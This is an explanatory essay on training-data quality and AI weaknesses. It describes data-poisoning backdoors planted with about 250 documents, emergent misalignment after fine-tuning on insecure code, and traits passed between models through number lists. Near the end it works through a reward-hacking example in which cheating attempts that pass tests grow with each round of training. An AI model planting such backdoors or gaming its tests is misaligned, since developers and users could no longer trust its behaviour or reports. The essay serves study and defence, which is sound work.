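The European Union's AI Act makes data quality a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 10, their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also suit the places and groups of people for which the system is intended. Developers must track where the data came from, how they labelled and cleaned them, and what gaps remain. They must also look for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination.

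Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. If the system continues to learn, they must limit the risk that its biased output becomes its future input, a problem related to model collapse. Where appropriate, they must also guard against adversarial examples and data poisoning.

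Neither article sets a numerical threshold. That is sensible, because the effect of 2% wrong labels can depend on which examples are mislabelled, but it leaves a lot to technical standards and regulators' judgement.

These duties were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

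## How a small amount of training data can change a model's behaviour

Researchers have changed the behaviour of large language models with a few hundred documents in pretraining, or a few thousand examples in fine-tuning. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, a document of 1,680 tokens is about one part in 155 million, so even a few hundred such documents are a tiny share of the data. Some researchers planted the data as an attacker would, which is called data poisoning. Others fine-tuned a model on one narrow task and found that it behaved differently in almost all contexts, or passed a trait from one model to another through data that looked harmless.

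### Poisoning with 250 documents

In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest study of poisoning in pretraining, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They tried to give each model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A model with this backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

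The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and at none with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share about 22 times smaller, but the result changed little. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of clean text. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents with all three amounts of clean text.

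Other backdoors gave similar results. When Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even though their share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

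### Why the number mattered more than the share

A very simple model shows how a small amount of training data can change behaviour. Let the log-odds of writing gibberish be a + wt, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent changes w in proportion to the prediction error times t. In clean text t is 0, so no amount of clean text changes w.

In a real network the same parameters serve many purposes, so training on clean text can interfere with a backdoor. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text. The number of separate updates to the parameters seems to matter too, because the attack needed more poisoned documents when many of them fell into the same batch.

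The finding that the number of examples matters may be compatible with the Hubble results, in which larger training sets reduced memorisation. Passages with 256 copies were easy to identify even in the larger sets, so a few hundred repetitions of the same lesson may be enough in both cases.

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because attackers have more places to put the same number of documents. Their experiments support only the weaker claim that simple attacks did not become harder in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier work found harder to implant. The models were also trained on relatively little text, at most 40 tokens per parameter, whereas a model with 8 billion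 parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has seen almost 1,900. The team did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training set and past the developer's filters.

### False medical claims

Medical misinformation in training data can affect a model's answers without a trigger, but correct text on the same subject works against it. Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University studied this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). According to NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the corrupted models did just as well as uncorrupted ones on ordinary medical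 benchmarks. Alber's group proposes comparing a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships.

The effect of false documents probably depends on their share of the documents about the same subject, not their share of the whole training set. Suppose 1,000 documents discuss a certain drug and an attacker adds 250 that make a false claim about it. A model that reproduces the proportions in its data would repeat the claim 20% of the time. If 100,000 documents discussed the drug, the figure would be 0.25%. Rarely discussed subjects should therefore be the most vulnerable, just as accidental label noise does the most harm to rare cases.

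### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

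In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the best-known rate of misaligned answers, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley's group selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The 6% figure is the better estimate of how often the model misbehaved on such questions, though it is still high for a model that had only learned to write bad code.

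Betley's group also trained models on two control datasets, one with secure code in the answers and one with the same insecure code, but requested for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class on security. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so the insecure code alone could not explain the effect.

Later work suggests that the educational control can also cause some misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions were worded like the training requests. For GPT-4o, the figure for the reworded questions was only 0.3%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which the educational data also raised misalignment,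 though less than the ordinary insecure code did. In the citing paper's own experiments, the misalignment rates did not show either dataset to be worse than the other. Stating a good purpose in the training data therefore seems to reduce the effect but not reliably remove it.

### A character learned in pretraining

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into 2.1 million separate features. They took 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad answers and strengthened them one at a time in the original model.

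The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Because the researchers changed the feature directly, these results are better evidence that it affects behaviour than a correlation would be.

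Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a malicious character because doing so makes that code more probable, and the model then shows the character's other habits too. They found the same effect when they used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers. A reward is a single number and contains very little information about how to be malicious in general, so the model probably had such a character already.

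Bayes' rule illustrates why the stated purpose could matter. Suppose the odds are initially 1,000 to 1 against a malicious author, and a malicious author is four times as likely as a helpful one to write insecure code without a warning. After ten independent examples of such code, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a malicious author, because 4¹⁰ is about a million. If the user has asked for insecure code for a class, both kinds of author are about equally likely to supply it, so the odds barely change. Fine-tuning does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, since GPT-4o still answered most questions acceptably after training on 6,000 examples.

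### Mixed and corrective data

Wang and colleagues tested how much bad data it takes to make a model misaligned by mixing good and bad answers in training sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was wrong. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the model still passed the tests at that level.

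Those tests may have missed something. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them the standard questions both unchanged and after an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Misaligned answers in % | Standard questions | With the Python instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
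| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

The good conversations had taught the models to behave well in conversation, but apparently had much less effect on their behaviour in anything that looked like programming. This resembles a backdoor, although nobody chose the trigger. In a similar experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

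Wang and colleagues reversed most of the damage with little data. Fine-tuning the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours remained slightly above their original level even after more training. Dubiński and colleagues trained their model on up to 10,000 good conversations. It then passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction, which is about ten times the rate without it, though far below the rates in the table. Corrective data appears to work well, but developers can't confirm that it has worked by testing the model only on ordinary questions.

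### Which models it affects

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o in 2026, but found it much less often in open-weight models. They fine-tuned 12 of these on secure and insecure code, twice each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned after the insecure code both times, while three others did so once. The two models affected both times were among the largest, with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the effect in all four models it tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, which fits the same pattern.

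The choice of training data matters as well as the model's size. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by James Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code, but a misalignment rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice. Insecure code may just be a weak way to produce misalignment in smaller models.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during fine-tuning. In the affected runs, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment became statistically detectable. They conclude that emergent misalignment comes from overtraining and that early stopping can prevent it. This seems too optimistic, because an early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one on adversarial prompts. Stopping early may sometimes hide the problem instead of preventing it.

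### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

The insecure code was at least visibly bad. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait from another through data with no apparent connection to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment:

1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers.
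2. They discarded any answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

The student often named the teacher's animal, although its training data did not mention animals. Cloud's group also transferred misalignment from a teacher to a student.

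Their theoretical explanation depends on the two models starting with the same parameters. Suppose the teacher has moved from this starting point by a small step a. On any input, its outputs then differ from the student's by about Ja, where the matrix J contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent with step size η, its own step is

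b = ηJᵀJa

and therefore a · b = η|Ja|², which is never negative. The student cannot move away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher's step was a gradient step that lowered some loss, such as a loss that rewards praise of cats, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, as long as both steps are small.

For example, let a model's output on numbers be w₁ + w₂ and its preference for cats be w₁, with both parameters starting at zero. If a teacher model's w₁ is raised to 0.1, its output on numbers also rises to 0.1. Training a student model to match this output by gradient descent raises both of the student's parameters to 0.05, which gives it half of the teacher's preference for cats. In a network with a different starting point, the parameters that affect numbers may not affect the preference for cats.

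### How much a shared starting point matters

The proof covers one small training step on the teacher's exact outputs, but real students take many steps, usually on sampled text. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the prediction with small language models that shared some features of their pretraining but not others. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The last column of the table covers only the runs in which a student exceeded every control.

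| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in the probability of naming the animal, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

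A shared starting point is therefore very helpful but not necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between larger OLMo and Qwen models, but it tested only three animals and could easily have missed effects as small as most of those in the table.

The numbers may also be more closely related to the teacher's trait than they appear. Tang and colleagues drew new numbers at random, keeping only how often the teacher had used each one. In Pythia models this preserved 40–92% of the transfer, so much of the signal was in which numbers the teacher favoured. In OLMo models it preserved only 5–36%. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work that traced most of the effect to a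 few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens.

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile artefact of LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the wording around the question. Wolves appeared in 8.9% of one student model's answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, they appeared in 50.4% when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, and in 12.9% without that instruction.

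The word "artefact" is too strong, since Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a Pythia model when they trained all its parameters. But the effect is sensitive to settings, which makes it hard to predict. Traits other than simple preferences can also pass between models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training a student on sampled data unrelated to letters raised its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

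### Tracing behaviour back to examples

If a model misbehaves, its developers will want to know which examples are responsible. Influence estimation predicts how a behaviour would change if they left an example out of training, without actually retraining the model. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied a classical statistical formula to this problem. For a model that has reached a minimum of its average loss over n examples, leaving out example z changes the loss on a test case q by about

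(1/n) g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

where g_q and g_z are the slopes of the two losses with respect to the parameters, and H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive value means that z helped the model with q.

The simplest case is a model that estimates an average. If one of ten measurements lies d above the average, the formula predicts that leaving it out lowers the average by d/10, but the true change is d/9. This error shrinks as the number of examples grows, but it can be large when a group of examples is left out. If half of the measurements lie d above the average, leaving them all out lowers the average by d, which is twice what the formula predicts.

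For a model with 13 billion parameters, the matrix H has about 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries, too many to store. Computing the gradient g_z for every training document also takes roughly as much computation as another pass through the data. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic therefore approximated H and searched only part of the training data to estimate influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters. A small share of the passages had most of the influence, but typical answers did not depend on just a handful of them.

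The estimates can also be wrong. Training usually stops before a deep network reaches a minimum, and in 2020 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found that the formula's estimates for such networks often differed from the results of retraining. Even retraining gives a noisy answer, because two runs on identical data produce different models. Feldman and Zhang's comparison of thousands of networks avoids the formula, but training that many networks is practical only for small image classifiers, not for large language models.

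### Why most single examples hardly matter

Most individual documents probably have no measurable effect on a large model. In the Hubble models, book passages that appeared only once were barely detectable. In the poisoning study, even 100 documents designed to create a backdoor failed to do so. A single example can matter if it is the only one of its kind, such as a rare case that the model has to memorise, but it then usually affects only very similar cases.

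This is compatible with the success of 250 poisoned documents. Leaving out any one of them leaves 249, which would almost certainly still be enough to create the backdoor, so each document's influence is close to zero. The same is true of the 6,000 examples of insecure code. Developers who estimate the influence of one example at a time could therefore miss all of the harmful data. They would do better to estimate the effect of removing whole groups of similar examples, such as everything from one source.

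## The argument that training data is the weak point of AI

If an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters using 250 documents, training data is an obvious weak point in AI systems. Many people go further and call data the "Achilles' heel" or "weakest link" of AI, but they use these phrases for two different claims. One is that training data is poor and developers do too little to improve it. The other is that models fail on cases their training data doesn't cover, however good that data is.

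If a self-driving car is trained on a million correctly labelled photographs of traffic, none of which shows a lorry on its side, checking the labels again won't help it recognise an overturned lorry. Another dataset might show every kind of vehicle but have half its cyclists labelled as pedestrians. Coverage is one dimension of data quality, so the claim that training data is of poor quality overlaps with the claim that it lacks coverage. But the two claims call for different remedies, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the other.

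### Poor and undervalued data

The best-known advocate of better data is Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain. In 2021 he began to promote "data-centric AI", which means holding the model fixed and improving its data instead of the reverse. Scale AI's *Doing the Data Work to Mitigate Data Cascades* (2021) quotes him comparing data to a chef's ingredients and arguing that much of the work in AI should shift to preparing data. In a talk that year, Ng described a system for finding defects in steel sheets. Its accuracy stayed at 76.2% after work on the model but rose to 93.1% after work on the data. Better data added much less in two similar projects he described, about 3 and 0.4 percentage points.

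Much of the later commentary comes from companies with a commercial interest in data, such as Scale AI, which sells labelled data. Corso and Cowan (2026) write in *AI models are choking on junk data* that "Quality data is now the constraint". Corso co-founded Voxel51, which makes software for managing visual data, and Cowan's firm has invested in it. These interests don't make them wrong, but their article contains little evidence. They define junk data as data that cannot move a model forward, so junk data is unhelpful by definition. They also blame junk data for OpenAI's decision to close its video app Sora, without showing that better data would have saved it.

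Some of this commentary is about the data that AI systems use after training, rather than their training data. TechRadar's *Poor data has become enterprise AI's weakest link*, by a partner at the technology company Intellias, is mostly about duplicated records and conflicting definitions in the business data that an AI system uses. These problems can lead a model to give wrong answers even if its training data is perfect. The article also attributes to the research firm Gartner a forecast that companies will abandon 60% of AI projects through 2026 for lack of suitable data. Gartner's 2025 forecast was that companies would abandon 60% of the projects that lack such data, not 60% of all AI projects.

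Kennesaw State University's *AI's Achilles' Heel* (2025) also mixes training data with the inputs a model receives in use, such as blurred images. It does explain that faults in images are hard to find because no simple rule can flag a wrongly labeled photograph the way one can flag a candy bar priced at $125. The best check is still to have a second person review the label.

### Cases beyond the data

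The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do badly on outliers, which are cases far from their training examples. In his essay *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, written before the 2026 results below, he calls outliers "still the Achilles' Heel of neural networks". One of his examples is a driverless-car crash involving an overturned double trailer, which the car's software apparently did not recognise.

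Marcus blames the way networks learn. Someone who knows the rule "add -ed" can apply it to a verb they have never heard, as in "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev", an example from his colleague Steven Pinker. A system that works by similarity has to find familiar verbs that resemble the new one. He thinks the mind combines both kinds of system and that AI needs rules as well as networks.

In his Harvard doctoral thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, Madan (2024) also calls failure on new distributions "the achilles heel of modern AI". He contrasts AI with Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, when his only preparation for a water landing had been a classroom discussion decades earlier. But Madan is much more hopeful about data than Marcus, arguing that diverse training data, alongside scale and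 network design, greatly improves performance on unfamiliar distributions. He also reports surprising limits to how well people generalise.

A simple case shows what they disagree about. A model sees inputs from 0 to 10, and the correct answer is always the input itself. For an input of 20, a nearest-neighbour method answers 10 and a fitted straight line answers 20. The data are the same, so the difference comes from the method. Adding examples up to 30 would also correct the nearest-neighbour method, until somebody tried 40. If networks are like the nearest-neighbour method, as Marcus believes, the deeper weakness is in the method and not the data. (The straight line is not always safer, since it is right only if the pattern continues.)

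### The argument in five premises

Few of these writers set out the argument in full. A version that covers both claims would be:

1. A model's behaviour comes mainly from its training data.
2. Flaws in the data, including gaps, reach the model's behaviour.
3. Ordinary tests share these flaws and therefore miss them.
4. Larger models and datasets do not remove them.
5. No other part of an AI system is weaker.

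The first four premises would make training data a weak point. Only the last makes it *the* weak point.

### Data, method and objective

Zhang's experiment with random labels is good evidence that behaviour comes mainly from data, because changing only the labels reduced test accuracy to chance. Yet with the same true labels, the plain networks did far worse than Inception. The labels made the larger difference, but no developer would use labels that bad. "Mainly" has no fixed meaning here, because how much of a model's behaviour comes from its data depends on which datasets and methods we compare.

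A model's predictions depend on its training objective as well as its data, so two models can differ without either being mistaken about the data. Suppose five parcels took 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 days to arrive, and a model must give a single prediction for all of them. It will predict 2 days (the mean) if training minimises the squared error and 1 day (the median) if training minimises the absolute error.

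Small networks that solve puzzles are a further objection to the premise. In the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 benchmarks, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports competitive results from networks with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, designed around the layout of the grids. Its developers trained it from scratch on puzzle data in about four hours on one processor, and it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles.

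This is the company's own result, and it doesn't separate the effect of the design from that of the data, because the developers also added altered copies of the training puzzles. The same network solved only about 17% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. Still, a suitable method evidently replaced a vast amount of general text. The premise is defensible if it means that data limit what a model can learn, but too strong if it means that they determine what the model does learn.

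### Flaws that pass through training and testing

Flaws in training data affect a model's behaviour most reliably when they follow a pattern, as when a hospital always records one form of pneumonia as bronchitis. Random errors mostly cancel out if there are enough similar examples, and later training can undo some damage, as it did for the misaligned version of GPT-4o. The premise therefore holds for systematic errors that later training doesn't correct.

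In practice, gaps in training data may matter more than errors. According to Scale AI, 54.7% of the practitioners interviewed about data cascades named the move from a controlled setting to a changing physical world as a cause, more than named any other. This fits the claim about coverage better than the claim that data are poor, which writers often cite the study to support.

The premise about tests describes common practice well. The pneumonia network, for example, did much better on held-out X-rays from the two sources it was trained on than on those from Indiana. TechRadar describes a similar problem in business, where a system succeeds on carefully selected records in a pilot project and then struggles with the company's real ones.

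However, developers can test a model on data from a different source than its training data. The Indiana X-rays revealed the problem, so a developer who tested only on X-rays from the original hospitals would have failed at evaluation as well as at data collection. Outside tests do not catch every flaw, since a network that relies on chest tubes could pass at every hospital. But when an outside test would have caught a flaw, the failure is about as much evidence that evaluation is the weak point as that data is.

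### More data and more varied data

More data of the same kind does not remove a systematic error, such as one from an instrument that always reads too high. Making the model larger does not solve the problem either. The number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor stayed about the same as models grew, and large image networks reproduced wrong labels more often than small ones.

More varied data can help, as it did for CLIP, but it is hard to say how much of the world's variety a dataset can cover. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange event on the road, and each happens on average once in 100 million kilometres of driving. A car would encounter one of them every 100,000 kilometres on average. Records of 10 million kilometres would contain only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds, 100 million kilometres about 632, and a billion kilometres nearly all of them. But even records of a billion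 kilometres would miss most kinds of event that are a thousand times rarer.

A driver doesn't need to have seen an overturned lorry to know that a large object in the road is dangerous. If models can generalize in this way, gaps in their data matter less than the calculation suggests. Testing them on tasks that were not in their training data would show whether they can.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a benchmark of this kind. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve every game.

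The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. If people need *h* actions to complete a level and the model needs *a* actions, the model scores (*h*/*a*)², capped at 1. A model that takes 100 actions where people need 10 therefore scores 1%. The scores below come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software around a model that determines, among other things, what the model remembers from one move to the next.

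| Model | Result published | Score in % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, revised in April | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 |

A model that solved every level with 26% more actions than people would score about 63%, so Astra's score of 62.7% does not mean that it solved 62.7% of the games.

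In March, the results strongly supported Marcus. People with no instructions solved every game, while models that had trained on much of the web's text scored almost nothing. Six months later, it is no longer credible that current networks cannot work out unfamiliar rules. With a different harness, Astra even used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI. (The median is an easier standard than the one The Decoder described in March, which was the second-best of ten first-time players.)

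Astra also kept notes in a compact symbolic shorthand of its own. In the standard harness, the model produced and used these symbols without the separate rule-based program that Marcus's account suggests it would need. Someone who agrees with Marcus might still take the shorthand as proof that AI needs symbols, and that may be true.

Developers may have raised these scores by training their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public, and considers such training plausible, though Anthropic has not explained the gain. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a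 game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a poor result on one game may mean little, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning then clarified that the gains on Witness were broad but much smaller. Opus 5 probably improved at both puzzle games in particular and reasoning in general, though it is unknown how much of the gain came from each.

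All of that concerns Opus 5. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as the model it replaced, with worse results on banking support, scientific programming and long texts. Evidently, a huge gain on new games does not always bring similar gains elsewhere.

The games also let a player try an action, see what happens and revise a guess, whereas a car approaching an obstacle such as the overturned trailer may have only one chance. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, and as efficiently.

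The newspaper Expansión reported in September 2026 that Marcus has also disputed that Astra is AGI. He may well be right, but a model can fall short of AGI and still solve problems its training data do not cover, so this reply does not defend the claim about outliers. Marcus wrote that generative AI will fail on things "far enough from the space of trained examples". That claim needs a measure of distance, because if failure is the only sign that a task is far enough away, no result can count against the claim. A fair test would require him to say in advance which tasks are too far.

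### Training data that the model produces

Reinforcement learning makes that distance harder to measure, because nobody collects the examples beforehand. If training data are the examples used to set a model's parameters, they include the model's own attempts and the scores those attempts receive. A developer could generate thousands of puzzle games and train a model on its attempts at them. The model would then be familiar with the general type of game in ARC-AGI-3, even if it had never seen those particular games.

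The coverage of such data depends on what the model can already do. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts and makes 64 attempts, the chance that its data contain at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6%. If practice on easier tasks raises its success rate to 5%, the chance becomes 96%. A model can therefore learn almost nothing from a collection of tasks that would teach a more capable model a great deal.

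A fault in the scoring procedure can also produce more errors with each round of training, whereas a wrong label in a fixed dataset remains a single error. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a programming task cheat in a way that always passes the tests, and the other 90% are honest and pass 30% of the time. If developers train the model to imitate the attempts that passed, cheating makes up 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.27), or 27%, of the next round of attempts. If the pass rates stay the same, the share rises to 55% and then 80%. Deleting the examples of cheating from one round helps little if the same tests keep accepting new ones.

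It seems clearer to blame the scoring procedure than the data, since the procedure is what developers have to repair. We could also call this a data problem, because the attempts carry wrong scores. That would make it easier to defend the claim that data is the weak point, but only because "data" would then include the scoring procedure, one of the parts it was supposed to be weaker than.

### Is another part weaker?

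People who build AI systems cite data as a major cause of failure, but not the most common one. *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed* (2024), by James Ryseff, Brandon De Bruhl and Sydne Newberry of the research organisation RAND, is based on interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers. The most common reason they gave for failure was that people misunderstood or miscommunicated what problem the project was meant to solve. The other four leading causes were a lack of suitable data, a preference for the latest technology over real needs, poor infrastructure for managing data and deploying models, and problems too difficult for AI.

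These are opinions, and engineers may blame managers more readily than their own work. But the study is more useful for ranking causes than the data-cascade interviews, which focused on data problems.

Even an exact count of causes might not identify the weakest part. In a hypothetical set of 100 failed projects, 60 had bad data, 60 had a badly chosen goal, and 20 had both. Perfect data alone would have saved only 40, as would perfect goals alone. Someone who asked only about data would report that bad data was at fault in 60% of failures.

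A better test is to change one part of a system while keeping the training data the same. ARC Prize did this with Astra. At the same reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The training data was the same in both comparisons, so the software around the model accounted for the difference.

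The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, on which harnesses are fair. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not software built to solve the benchmark. Tests with Duke University show why he excludes such software. With a hand-written harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's developers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The hand-written strategy did not carry over to the new game, so this was not a typical failure beyond the training data, although it resembles one.

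For Astra on these games, then, the harness was weaker than the training data. But at the hospital that records a form of pneumonia as bronchitis, the training data are the weakest part, and no harness would correct the diagnoses.
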